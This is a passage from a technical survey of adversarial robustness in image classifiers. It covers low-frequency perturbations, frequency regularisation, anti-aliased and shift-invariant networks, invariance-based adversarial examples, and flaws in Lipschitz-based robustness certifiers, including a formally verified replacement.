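- On the adversarially trained network, it made the attack stronger when the attack took a single step or aimed for a chosen class. With ten steps and no chosen class, the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently, and the restriction gave no advantage.
- When the attack targeted the adversarially trained network but the perturbed images then went through one of the four filters, the low-frequency version was much more successful. The winning filter gave no protection against it at all.

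Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed perturbations on one network and used them on another. Restricting perturbations to low frequencies improved transfer to the defended networks but not between undefended networks. Perturbations aimed at a chosen class did not transfer to the defended networks, whether or not they were restricted to low frequencies. Overall, the defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one, which means that much of their apparent robustness depended on attackers using high frequencies.

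Krishnamachari and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of adversarially trained networks to low frequencies. In the formula above, s is larger for these networks, so restricting an attack to low frequencies weakens it less.

On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies never helped. Sharma and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at 8/255 and raised its error rate to 54.6% using all frequencies, 46.4% using the lowest half along each axis and 26.5% using the lowest eighth. They attribute the difference from ImageNet to CIFAR-10's smaller images. A CIFAR-10 image has at most 16 cycles across its width, which is also the limit of the narrowest low-frequency band they used on ImageNet.

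Low-frequency perturbations are easier to see at the same ℓ∞ size. At 16/255, Sharma and colleagues judged the unrestricted perturbations imperceptible but could see smooth patches in the low-frequency images, though a standing woman was still recognisable. Guo and colleagues found their white-box perturbations imperceptible in every band, but those changed each value by only 1 to 3 levels on average. The ℓ∞ size is therefore a poor guide to visibility, and part of the low-frequency attack's success at 16/255 came from perturbations that a person would notice.

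### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset, so the perturbations are not inherently high-frequency or low-frequency. In their view, the early success of blurring and JPEG compression in removing perturbations led researchers to conclude that they were high-frequency. They add that the opposite experiment, removing the low frequencies, is impossible because it would also delete most of what identifies the object.

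In ResNet-18 networks under PGD attack, the slope of the winning class's score along each DCT frequency varied with the dataset. For a CIFAR-10 network trained normally, the slopes were largest at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted the largest slopes to low frequencies. For ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet networks trained normally, the slopes were already largest at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further there.

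Results from attacks restricted to one frequency at a time agreed with the slope measurements. On CIFAR-10, high frequencies did the most damage to the ordinary network and low frequencies to the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness at every frequency without changing the overall pattern. Maiya and colleagues found the same trends when they repeated the slope measurements with VGG-16, another convolutional architecture, and with ℓ2 attacks. They also shrank the ImageNet images and concluded that the dataset mattered, not just image size, which conflicts with Sharma and colleagues' explanation.

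A separate experiment suggests that the datasets differ in how much networks need low frequencies during training. Maiya and colleagues deleted random frequencies from the training images and tested the networks on complete ones. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny-ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network could evidently learn most of what it needed from higher frequencies, where a small perturbation can disturb it without much visible change.

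Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial perturbations restricted to one band. These networks resisted attacks in the same band, even when that was the lowest band. Maiya and colleagues present this as evidence against Yin and colleagues, but the earlier finding concerned real fog, and Yin's network had become more robust to single low-frequency waves. Maiya and colleagues also gradually shifted the training perturbations from high to low frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, this raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy, except that robustness on ImageNet fell sharply near the low-frequency end. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply.

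In all the ℓ∞ experiments, the "low-frequency" perturbations were not purely low-frequency, because taking the sign of a smooth pattern gives it sharp edges, which contain high frequencies. This weakness is unlikely to explain the difference between datasets, since the ℓ2 experiments don't have it and their results agree with the ℓ∞ ones.

### Fourier-sensitivity and frequency regularisation

If a network's sensitivity determines which frequencies an attack uses, changing that sensitivity during training might make the network more robust. Krishnamachari and colleagues change it with the training penalty from their fog experiment. To compute the penalty, they take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, average it over the colour channels and apply a Fourier transform scaled to preserve length. The result, G[u, v], is the slope of the loss along each wave. They group the frequencies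 into rings, where ring k contains those at a distance of about k from zero, and compute

P[k] = (sum of |G[u, v]|² over ring k) / (sum of |G[u, v]|² over all rings).

The constant pattern is left out. The list of these shares, averaged over images, is the network's Fourier-sensitivity.

The shares in the formula always add up to 1, so they show how sensitivity is distributed across frequencies but not how large it is. Multiplying a network's gradient by ten at every frequency would leave its Fourier-sensitivity unchanged. Ring k contains about 2πk frequencies, so a network equally sensitive to every frequency would have about seven times as much energy in ring 14 as in ring 2.

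The penalty adds λ times an unwanted share to the usual loss. For images N pixels wide, the low-frequency version penalises rings beyond N/6, the high-frequency version those below N/3, and the middle-frequency version those outside the range from N/6 to N/3. A fourth version rewards an even spread over the rings. Each training step needs an extra backward pass because the penalty depends on a gradient.

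The table gives the accuracy of ResNet50 networks in per cent, with λ = 0.5. "Filtered" means that a low-pass filter removed every frequency beyond ring 5 for CIFAR-10 and beyond ring 20 for a set of 25 ImageNet classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, filtered | ImageNet classes, clean | ImageNet classes, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 18.6 | 84.6 | 54.2 |
| Low-frequency penalty | 87.1 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 67.8 |
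| Middle-frequency penalty | 90.6 | 46.2 | 86.2 | 59.0 |
| High-frequency penalty | 93.5 | 25.1 | 87.3 | 52.2 |
| Even spread | 87.9 | 45.0 | 88.5 | 65.3 |
| Adversarial training | 81.6 | 67.5 | 81.8 | 54.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency penalty lowered clean accuracy by 7.8 points and made the network far less dependent on fine detail. On the ImageNet classes, the same penalty barely lowered clean accuracy, while an even spread raised it by 3.9 points and raised accuracy on foggy images from 44.6% to 59.7%. Doubling λ for the low-frequency penalty raised accuracy on out-of-focus images to 71.5%, compared with 59.2% after ordinary training.

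On images perturbed by single waves of ℓ2 norm 4, the low-frequency penalty raised average accuracy from 31.5% to 47.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.4% to 91.0% on SVHN. The middle-frequency penalty raised it to 54.3% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it to 70.9% on SVHN. The best penalty therefore depends on the dataset and the expected perturbation.

Krishnamachari and colleagues also ran PGD against these networks, and the perturbations shifted towards the frequencies the networks were more sensitive to. For example, PGD produced middle-frequency perturbations for a network trained to rely on middle frequencies. The researchers published no accuracy under attack for the regularised networks. Since the penalty controls only each frequency band's share of the sensitivity, there is no reason to expect the smallest successful perturbation to get larger.

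### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of compression include attacks adapted to the defence. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) compares JPEG with two neural compressors, and in some of its experiments the attack computes its gradients through the compressor. *Keep It Real* also tested neural compressors this way. With two of them, designed to produce realistic images, accuracy fell little under adaptive attacks, whereas with JPEG it fell nearly to zero.

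*DefenseSplat* (2026) filters out high frequencies to protect software that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs. Attacks of size 16/255 reduced the matching of image features between clean and attacked photographs by 13.8% at high frequencies and 2.4% at low ones. Stronger attacks shifted towards low frequencies, but the paper argues that the filter still removes part of the perturbation. This argument applies only to attackers who ignore the filter, since a perturbation containing only low frequencies would pass through it.

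An attacker may also be able to add perturbations after the filter. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) studies perturbations added to images that have already been compressed. The compression then can't remove them, and the attacker doesn't need a gradient through the compression step.

*TaFD* (2026) uses frequencies to recognise attacks. A classifier matches the spectrum of the input to a kind of attack and sends the image to a part of the system trained for that kind. In the adaptive test, the attack was also designed to mislead this classifier. For two kinds of attack, the classifier was then almost always wrong, but the system as a whole was no easier to fool. *TaFD* suggests that this is because changing the spectrum to resemble another kind of attack weakens the perturbation and brings it within the range that the receiving part of the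 system can handle.

The paper also reports that the two goals pulled the gradient in conflicting directions, so it is unclear whether the defence is strong or the combined attack was hard to optimise.

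## Shift-invariant networks and their adversarial robustness

Low-pass filters can also go inside a network, mainly to make its predictions independent of an object's position, so that a photograph of a cat is still classified as a cat after a one-pixel shift. In experiments, better shift invariance has by itself brought little robustness to small additive adversarial perturbations, and in some cases networks with better shift invariance have been less robust.

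### Aliasing

Even with circular padding and a final average over all positions, a convolutional network loses its shift invariance if a layer subsamples its input. A layer with stride 2 keeps every second value, so from the alternating signal +1, −1, +1, −1 it keeps either +1, +1 or −1, −1. Shifting the input by one sample switches between these two outputs, and later averaging can't undo the change.

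The same thing happens to some degree at every frequency. On a signal of N samples, the waves with k and k + N/2 cycles have the same values at all even positions. If the layer keeps only those positions, the spectrum of its output is

Y[k] = (X[k] + X[k + N/2])/2.

The high frequency folds onto the low one, which is called aliasing. Shifting the input by one sample multiplies X[k] by e^(−2πik/N) and X[k + N/2] by the negative of that number. The plus sign in the formula therefore becomes a minus sign, which changes the strength of the output wave. If a low-pass filter removes X[k + N/2] before subsampling, the strength stays the same.

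Max-pooling has the same problem, because it amounts to taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling over pairs returns 0, 1, 0, 1, but 1, 1, 1, 1 after the signal is shifted by one sample.

### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's remedy, BlurPool, inserts a blur between the two steps. With the filter [1, 2, 1]/4, the two outputs in the example become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, and the distance between them falls from 1.41 to 0.5. Zhang likewise replaces a strided convolution with a convolution at every position, followed by the ReLU, a blur, and subsampling.

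Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network predicts the same class for two different shifts of an image. On ImageNet, the blur filter [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16 raised ResNet50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%. Its accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring discards information. On CIFAR-10, a seven-weight filter raised the consistency of a VGG network trained without shifted images from 88.1% to 98.1%. When the training images were shifted, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy on shifted test images fell by 0.6 points.

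The blurred ResNet50 also had a lower error rate on images with common corruptions (58.1% instead of 60.6%), and the improvement was larger on Gaussian noise (64.3% instead of 68.7%). The study's only attacker could shift the image but not add a perturbation to it, and Zhang left adversarial perturbations to future work.

The gain of the subsampling step suggests how much robustness to expect from blurring first. Keeping every second row and column has a worst-case gain of 1, but the gain for a constant image, which loses three quarters of its values, is only 1/2. Blurring with [1, 2, 1]/4 in both directions before subsampling lowers the worst-case gain to 1/2, so no perturbation has a higher gain than a constant one. For max-pooling, however, the product bound stays the same. Taking the maximum at every position uses overlapping 2 × 2 patches and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Multiplying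 this by the 1/2 from blurring and subsampling gives 1, the same constant as non-overlapping max-pooling.

### Alias-free pooling

A short blur weakens the frequencies that cause aliasing but does not remove them. At the cut-off, a quarter of a cycle per sample, [1, 2, 1]/4 still has a gain of 0.5 and [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16 a gain of 0.25. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) uses such short filters on the grounds that an ideal low-pass filter requires too much computation.

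Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, implemented the ideal filter with a Fourier transform. Their FLC pooling transforms each channel, keeps only the frequencies below the cut-off, and transforms the result back at half the height and width. Using 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, they compared it with standard downsampling, BlurPool and an adaptive BlurPool from *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020), which chooses a different blur for each part of the image. The table gives percentages. The last two columns are for networks trained on FGSM perturbations of ℓ∞ size 8/255, and AutoAttack used the same size.

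| Downsampling | Clean, ordinary training | Consistency, ordinary training | Clean, FGSM training | AutoAttack, FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 | 86.5 | 90.8 | 0.0 |
| BlurPool | 95.0 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Adaptive BlurPool | 95.0 | 91.5 | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| FLC pooling | 94.7 | 94.5 | 84.8 | 36.7 |

FLC pooling gave the best consistency. BlurPool did not help, which Grabinski and colleagues attribute to its design for larger images. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the large gains Zhang measured with BlurPool on CIFAR-10, though he used other architectures.

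With ordinary training, FLC pooling barely improved adversarial robustness. Accuracy rose from 7.2% to 10.0% under PGD at 1/255, and from 6.7% to 11.3% under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that removing aliasing is not enough by itself.

The large effect came with FGSM training. The other three networks suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist FGSM but has almost no defence against stronger attacks. Grabinski and colleagues observed that aliasing increased when this happened, and FLC pooling prevented the overfitting. Training took 34.5 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 115.4 for PGD training. On ImageNet, their network reached 27.3% accuracy under attack at 4/255, below two networks trained with slower methods (29.2% and 35.0%). Attacks on the FLC network also shifted from fine patterns to the image's overall structure,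 which is consistent with the low-frequency sensitivity of other adversarially trained networks.

Adaptive BlurPool raised consistency by 5 points, but the FGSM-trained network still had no robustness, so these results don't show that shift invariance itself prevents the overfitting.

FLC pooling cuts off the spectrum abruptly, which leaves ripples next to edges in the downsampled image. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) smoothed the cut-off and tested four architectures on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Both kinds of pooling improved accuracy on corrupted images for all four. Under APGD, an adaptive version of PGD, FLC pooling changed accuracy by −3.1 to +2.1 points, and the smoothed version by −0.8 to +2.7. All these networks kept at least 66% accuracy, so the attack must have been much weaker than the one in 2022 that reduced accuracy to between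 7% and 10%.

### What anti-aliasing leaves undone

Even an ideal filter doesn't make a network exactly shift-invariant, because the ReLUs create new high frequencies. For example, a wave that repeats every eight samples is well below the cut-off. Keeping every second sample gives 1, 0, −1, 0, which a ReLU turns into 1, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.25. If the wave first shifts by one sample, the kept values are 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, and the average after the ReLU is 0.35. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) makes the same point about nonlinear steps and reports that anti-aliased networks were invariant on images like their training data, but on atypical images a one-pixel shift could still change the prediction up to 20% of the time.

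*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieves exact invariance to circular shifts without blurring. Its subsampling step keeps the grid (even or odd positions, for a one-dimensional signal) whose values have the largest norm, so shifting the image does not change which values it keeps.

This choice can make the network less stable under additive perturbations. In the signal 5, 3, 0, 4, the even positions hold 5 and 0, and the odd positions hold 3 and 4. Both pairs have norm 5. Changing the first value from 5.01 to 4.99 switches the output from the first pair to the second, and the output's average jumps from about 2.5 to 3.5. The step therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, although images so close to a tie may be rare.

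### One bright pixel

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that exact invariance can itself be harmful. (Vasu Singla is not the Singla who worked on skew orthogonal convolution.) Their simplest example has two classes with one image each. Both images have a grey background of zeros, with a single pixel of +1 in one and −1 in the other.

A linear classifier that only has to handle one fixed position can read that pixel and ignore the rest. Its boundary lies where the pixel equals 0, at distance 1 from both images. A shift-invariant linear classifier has to give the same answer wherever the pixel is, and the following argument shows that it can use only the image's mean:

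1. Let the classifier compare w · x with a threshold, where w has length 1. All shifts of the first image x₁ must score above the threshold and all shifts of the second image x₂ below it.
2. Over all d circular shifts, every weight meets every pixel once. The average score of an image x is therefore (Σw)(Σx)/d.
3. The gap between the lowest score of the first class and the highest score of the second is at most the difference between their averages, (Σw)(Σx₁ − Σx₂)/d.
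4. A vector of length 1 has a sum of at most √d, so the gap is at most |Σx₁ − Σx₂|/√d. Equal weights of 1/√d reach this limit.

With the bright and dark pixels, Σx₁ − Σx₂ = 2, so the gap is 2/√d and each image lies 1/√d from the boundary. For a 32 × 32 image (d = 1,024), that distance is about 0.03. An attacker can cross the boundary by subtracting slightly more than 1/1,024 from every pixel of the bright-pixel image. If the range from −1 to 1 covers an 8-bit scale, this is about an eighth of one step.

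Both classifiers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Their difference in robustness comes entirely from the margin, so limiting the gain of each layer would not help.

Singla and colleagues proved that some nonlinear networks behave the same way on this problem. They studied two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width, where training follows a known formula. A fully connected network learns the boundary at distance 1. A convolutional network that averages over all positions learns the boundary where the pixels sum to zero, at distance 1/√d. Trained networks of finite width also needed perturbations of about these sizes.

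A shift-invariant network can be less fragile than this. The rule "brightest pixel plus darkest pixel" is unaffected by shifts and gives 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. Its Lipschitz constant is √2, so both images are 0.71 from the boundary at any image size. No shift-invariant classifier can exceed this distance for both classes, because a bright pixel and a dark pixel at different positions are only √2 apart. Invariance alone therefore reduces the distance from 1 to 0.71, and the further fall to 0.03 comes from relying on the mean. Pooling by Euclidean length, which Hu and colleagues use in LipNeXt (2026), also allows a distance of 0.71 if the classifier subtracts the length of the negative values from the length of the positive ones.

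### Experiments on real and synthetic data

The best-controlled experiment on real data changed only the padding. Singla and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Full circular padding makes it shift-invariant. Consistency rose from 18% without padding to 98% with full padding, and the more consistent networks were less robust to PGD.

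Their other comparisons involve different architectures. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, fully connected networks had about the same clean accuracy as shift-invariant ones and were more robust to PGD. On SVHN, residual networks were more accurate on clean images but less accurate under strong attacks.

On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a sparse fully connected network were less consistent (35% and 29%) than the residual networks (more than 75%), and their accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least consistent network (78%, against more than 85% for the others) and the most robust. Two vision transformers with consistencies of 78% and 84% were more robust than two residual networks with consistencies of 87% and 88%.

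AlexNet differs from a ResNet in many ways besides consistency, including its depth and far lower clean accuracy, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the cause. FLC pooling allows a closer comparison on natural images because only the downsampling changes. It raised consistency by 8 points on CIFAR-10, and robustness to PGD rose slightly instead of falling. However, neither network was exactly invariant, and both had so little robustness that a small loss of it would have been hard to detect.

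Singla and colleagues also found data on which the shift-invariant network was more robust. They created two datasets of 2,000-sample signals. In the first, every training signal was a random vector perpendicular to all the others. In the second, one class contained waves with an odd number of cycles and the other contained waves with an even number. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation that an attack needed to succeed.

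| Training signals | Signals per class | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

Shifting a random signal produces vectors in up to 2,000 new directions, and the network has to classify all of them correctly. Shifting a wave produces only combinations of a sine and a cosine that were already in the class, so invariance adds no constraints. A linear shift-invariant classifier could not separate the waves, because every wave has a mean of zero.

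A third dataset suggested that the gap between the classes matters more than the number of directions. Singla and colleagues gave all signals in a class a common component. With 200 signals per class, increasing this component from 0 to 0.3 raised the perturbation an attack needed to fool a fully connected network from 0.060 to 0.170, close to the 0.181 needed with 50 signals per class. They call their explanation tentative. Whether shift invariance harms robustness on photographs therefore depends on how much closer the classes get when each includes every shift of its images, which these experiments did not measure.

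### Changes that a network ignores

A network can also be invariant to changes that alter an input's true class. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call the altered input an invariance-based adversarial example.

Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn any such list back into an image. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 numbers were the class scores, and the classifier did not use the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, so its insensitivity to the change was not due to poor training. A gradient-based search found similar images for an ordinary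 ResNet-152.

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't rule out such errors, since a constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero and still makes them. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the errors to the softmax loss, which doesn't train a network to use further evidence once a few features predict the class.

### A certified radius that is too large

A small perturbation can change an image's true class, and a certificate that covers it then guarantees a mistake. Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that turns an image of a 3 into what people would call a 5. If a network correctly labels the original and certifies it for a radius above ε*, it must label the 5 as a 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that with a smaller radius, the network may still fail on larger perturbations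 that leave the class unchanged. No single radius separates harmless changes from meaningful ones, because ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances don't match human perception.

The usual perturbation radii can be large, as on MNIST. Its pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A network gives that grey image one label, so at this radius it could correctly certify images of only one digit. At 0.4, an attacker can fade the old strokes from 1 to 0.6 and draw new ones at 0.4.

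Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 digits automatically and 50 by hand, all within this limit, and showed them to 40 people. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label. The automatic method succeeded on 37% of its images and the manual one on 88%.

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as its certificates would suggest, but it agreed with the human viewers on only 63% of these examples and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof behind the certificates was correct, but it guaranteed that the prediction would stay the same even for images whose true class had changed.

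Networks without a certificate showed the same error. At ℓ∞ 0.3, on the images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network's output matched the new label 33% of the time, while the output of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network never did. These figures come from few images, since only 21 of the 100 automatic attempts succeeded at that size. But Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks for different radii, and even those trained for less than 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one. Jacobsen (2019) likewise reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

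Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the class in the dataset without defining it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and a perturbation of 0.4 hardly affects that number. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made such features less useful, and the resulting networks' labels matched people's more often. In this case, training for invariance to position made a network less likely to miss changes in the digit's shape. Even with these digits, networks trained to resist large perturbations matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

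### Radii for photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large perturbations. On photographs, the radii in use are much smaller than most perturbations that change an image's class. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry using perturbations of ℓ2 size 19 and 22. BRONet and LipNeXt certify radii of 0.14 to 1, so their certificates cannot force a network to keep the old label after changes this large.

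Small objects are an exception. If a 5 × 5 pixel object differs from its background by 0.1 in each of three colour channels, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of √75 × 0.1, or about 0.87, can erase it. A certificate of radius 1 would require the network to keep the same prediction after the object is gone.

The margin of safety is also narrower in ℓ∞. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. They also cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. The usual limit of 8/255 is below both, but some researchers have trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand 32/255, which Tramèr and colleagues think may be too much.

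## A certifier that issued false guarantees

If a program understates a network's Lipschitz constant, it overstates the certified radius. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that this could happen in the reference implementation of GloRo, the training method that adds a "not certified" class. They then wrote a replacement and proved its code correct.

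### Errors in GloRo's certifier

For their main demonstration, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This rescaling leaves the network's predictions and its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but it made GloRo's estimate of the constant far too small. The program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. An attack found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Even if that number includes all 155 images that the network already misclassified, the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

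The cause was a safeguard against division by zero. GloRo estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 after each pass. The program divided by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹, which matters only when the length is tiny. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 10⁻⁵. One pass multiplies the vector by the square of the weight, 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ restores its length only to 0.09. The vector keeps shrinking with each pass, and eventually the estimate falls too. GloRo's estimate here was 0.0000094 instead of 0.00001. Smaller weights make the error much larger.

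Tobler and colleagues also found an error in how the program handled ties. To find the runner-up, it excluded every class whose score equalled the highest, not just the predicted class. If all the scores were equal, no runner-up remained and the program certified the prediction at any radius. But a tie means the input lies on a decision boundary, where the correct radius is zero. The researchers obtained such false certificates on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by searching for inputs that gave every class a score of zero.

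Rounding caused another failure. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest positive number that float32 represents at full precision, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and certified everything. The squares of these weights probably rounded to zero.

Someone could exploit the errors in the Lipschitz constant by publishing a network that seems far more robust than it is. But on three normally trained networks, GloRo's results were within 0.3 percentage points of the verified program's. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training but not for certifying predictions in safety-critical systems.

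### Power iteration and spectral normalisation

Power iteration can underestimate the Lipschitz constant even in bug-free code. The method computes the ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ for one vector v at a time. In exact arithmetic this ratio can't exceed the spectral norm, so stopping the iteration early usually gives an estimate that is too low. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, the estimate may never reach the norm.

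These errors multiply across layers. If each of ten layers has a spectral norm of 1 but power iteration stops at 0.8, the program computes a product of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, instead of 1, and reports a radius 9.3 times too large. If it reported a radius of 0.141, the valid guarantee would be only 0.015.

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and co-authors introduced in 2018, has the same weakness, because it divides a layer's weights by a power-iteration estimate of their norm. If the estimate is 0.8 and the true norm is 1, the normalised layer has a norm of 1.25 rather than the intended 1. For convolutions, the original version estimates the norm of the kernel matrix instead of the norm of the convolution. Even if that estimate is exact, the true norm of a 3 × 3 convolution can be up to three times as large, by the earlier result of Tsuzuku and colleagues.

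An error of 20% per layer is pessimistic. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* tested power iteration on 100 random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices. The estimate was on average 3.3% too low after 10 passes and 0.14% too low after 100. An error of 3.3% in each of ten layers would still overstate the radius by about 40%. Convergence is slowest when the two largest singular values are nearly equal, and some matrices needed up to 5,000 passes.

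Power iteration can also cause a valid upper-bound formula to return a value below the true norm. For one layer of a ResNet18, such a method returned 2.03, while the layer's norm was about 2.05.

### Gram iteration

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The Frobenius norm therefore can't be smaller than the largest singular value. Each pass replaces the matrix W by WᵀW, which squares every singular value. After t passes, the method takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring with t square roots. With p = 2^(t+1), the result is

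(s₁^p + s₂^p + …)^(1/p),

where s₁ is the largest singular value. This expression is never below s₁. As p grows, the smaller singular values contribute less and less, so the result approaches s₁.

The table compares the two methods on the matrix diag(1, 0.9), whose spectral norm is 1. Power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

| Passes | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
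| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

Stopping Gram iteration early overestimates the norm, so the certified radius is too small but still valid. For a matrix with r singular values, the estimate is at most r^(1/p) times the true norm. With 128 singular values and 11 passes, it is at most 0.12% too high.

On the random matrices, Gram iteration's estimate was only 0.0007% too high after 10 passes. Each pass multiplies whole matrices, which takes more computation than multiplying a matrix by a vector, but the method needs far fewer passes. For a convolution with circular padding, it runs on the matrix at each frequency and takes the largest result.

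Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large or too small for the computer to represent, so Gram iteration also has to rescale them. The program must record every scaling factor and undo the scaling at the end, or the result may no longer be an upper bound.

### The verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each function must guarantee, and the verifier checks a proof that the code meets that guarantee for every permitted input. The certifier computes Lipschitz bounds for the network, then uses them to check individual predictions.

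It computes a separate constant for the difference between each pair of class scores, rather than one constant for the whole network. Each constant is the product of the hidden layers' norms and the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows in the final layer. A prediction passes only if the predicted class's score exceeds each other class's score by more than the corresponding constant times the radius.

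The program does all calculations in exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it truncates numbers to 16 decimal places during Gram iteration and adds back a bound on what it discarded. It computes square roots with a method that also approaches the answer from above, repeatedly replacing a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. For √2, starting from 2, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422.

The table gives the results. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column is the difference from GloRo's own figure in percentage points.

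| Dataset | Radius | Hidden units | Time to compute bounds | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 98.4 | 95.40 | −0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 1,664 | 20 minutes | 89.1 | 79.54 | −0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 1,536 | 19 hours | 57.7 | 35.95 | −0.22 |

Once the bounds are ready, checking a prediction takes about 8 milliseconds, and the proof barely reduces certified accuracy. The larger drawback is that the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without offsets. Unverified networks with other architectures, such as BRONet and LipNeXt, certify about twice as many CIFAR-10 images at the same radius.

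The proof also relies on several standard facts of linear algebra that Tobler and colleagues gave the verifier without proof, including that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm. Users have to trust Dafny itself, too. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but in practice networks round their results.

### Rounding in the network

A network that rounds has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two arbitrarily close inputs can fall on different sides of a rounding threshold and produce outputs that differ by a fixed amount. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for cases where this invalidates the verified certifier's guarantees.

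False certificates exist for all three networks in the table, but in float32 their radii were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. In the 16-bit format float16, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii in the table, a PGD search over 8-bit images found no false certificates in float32.

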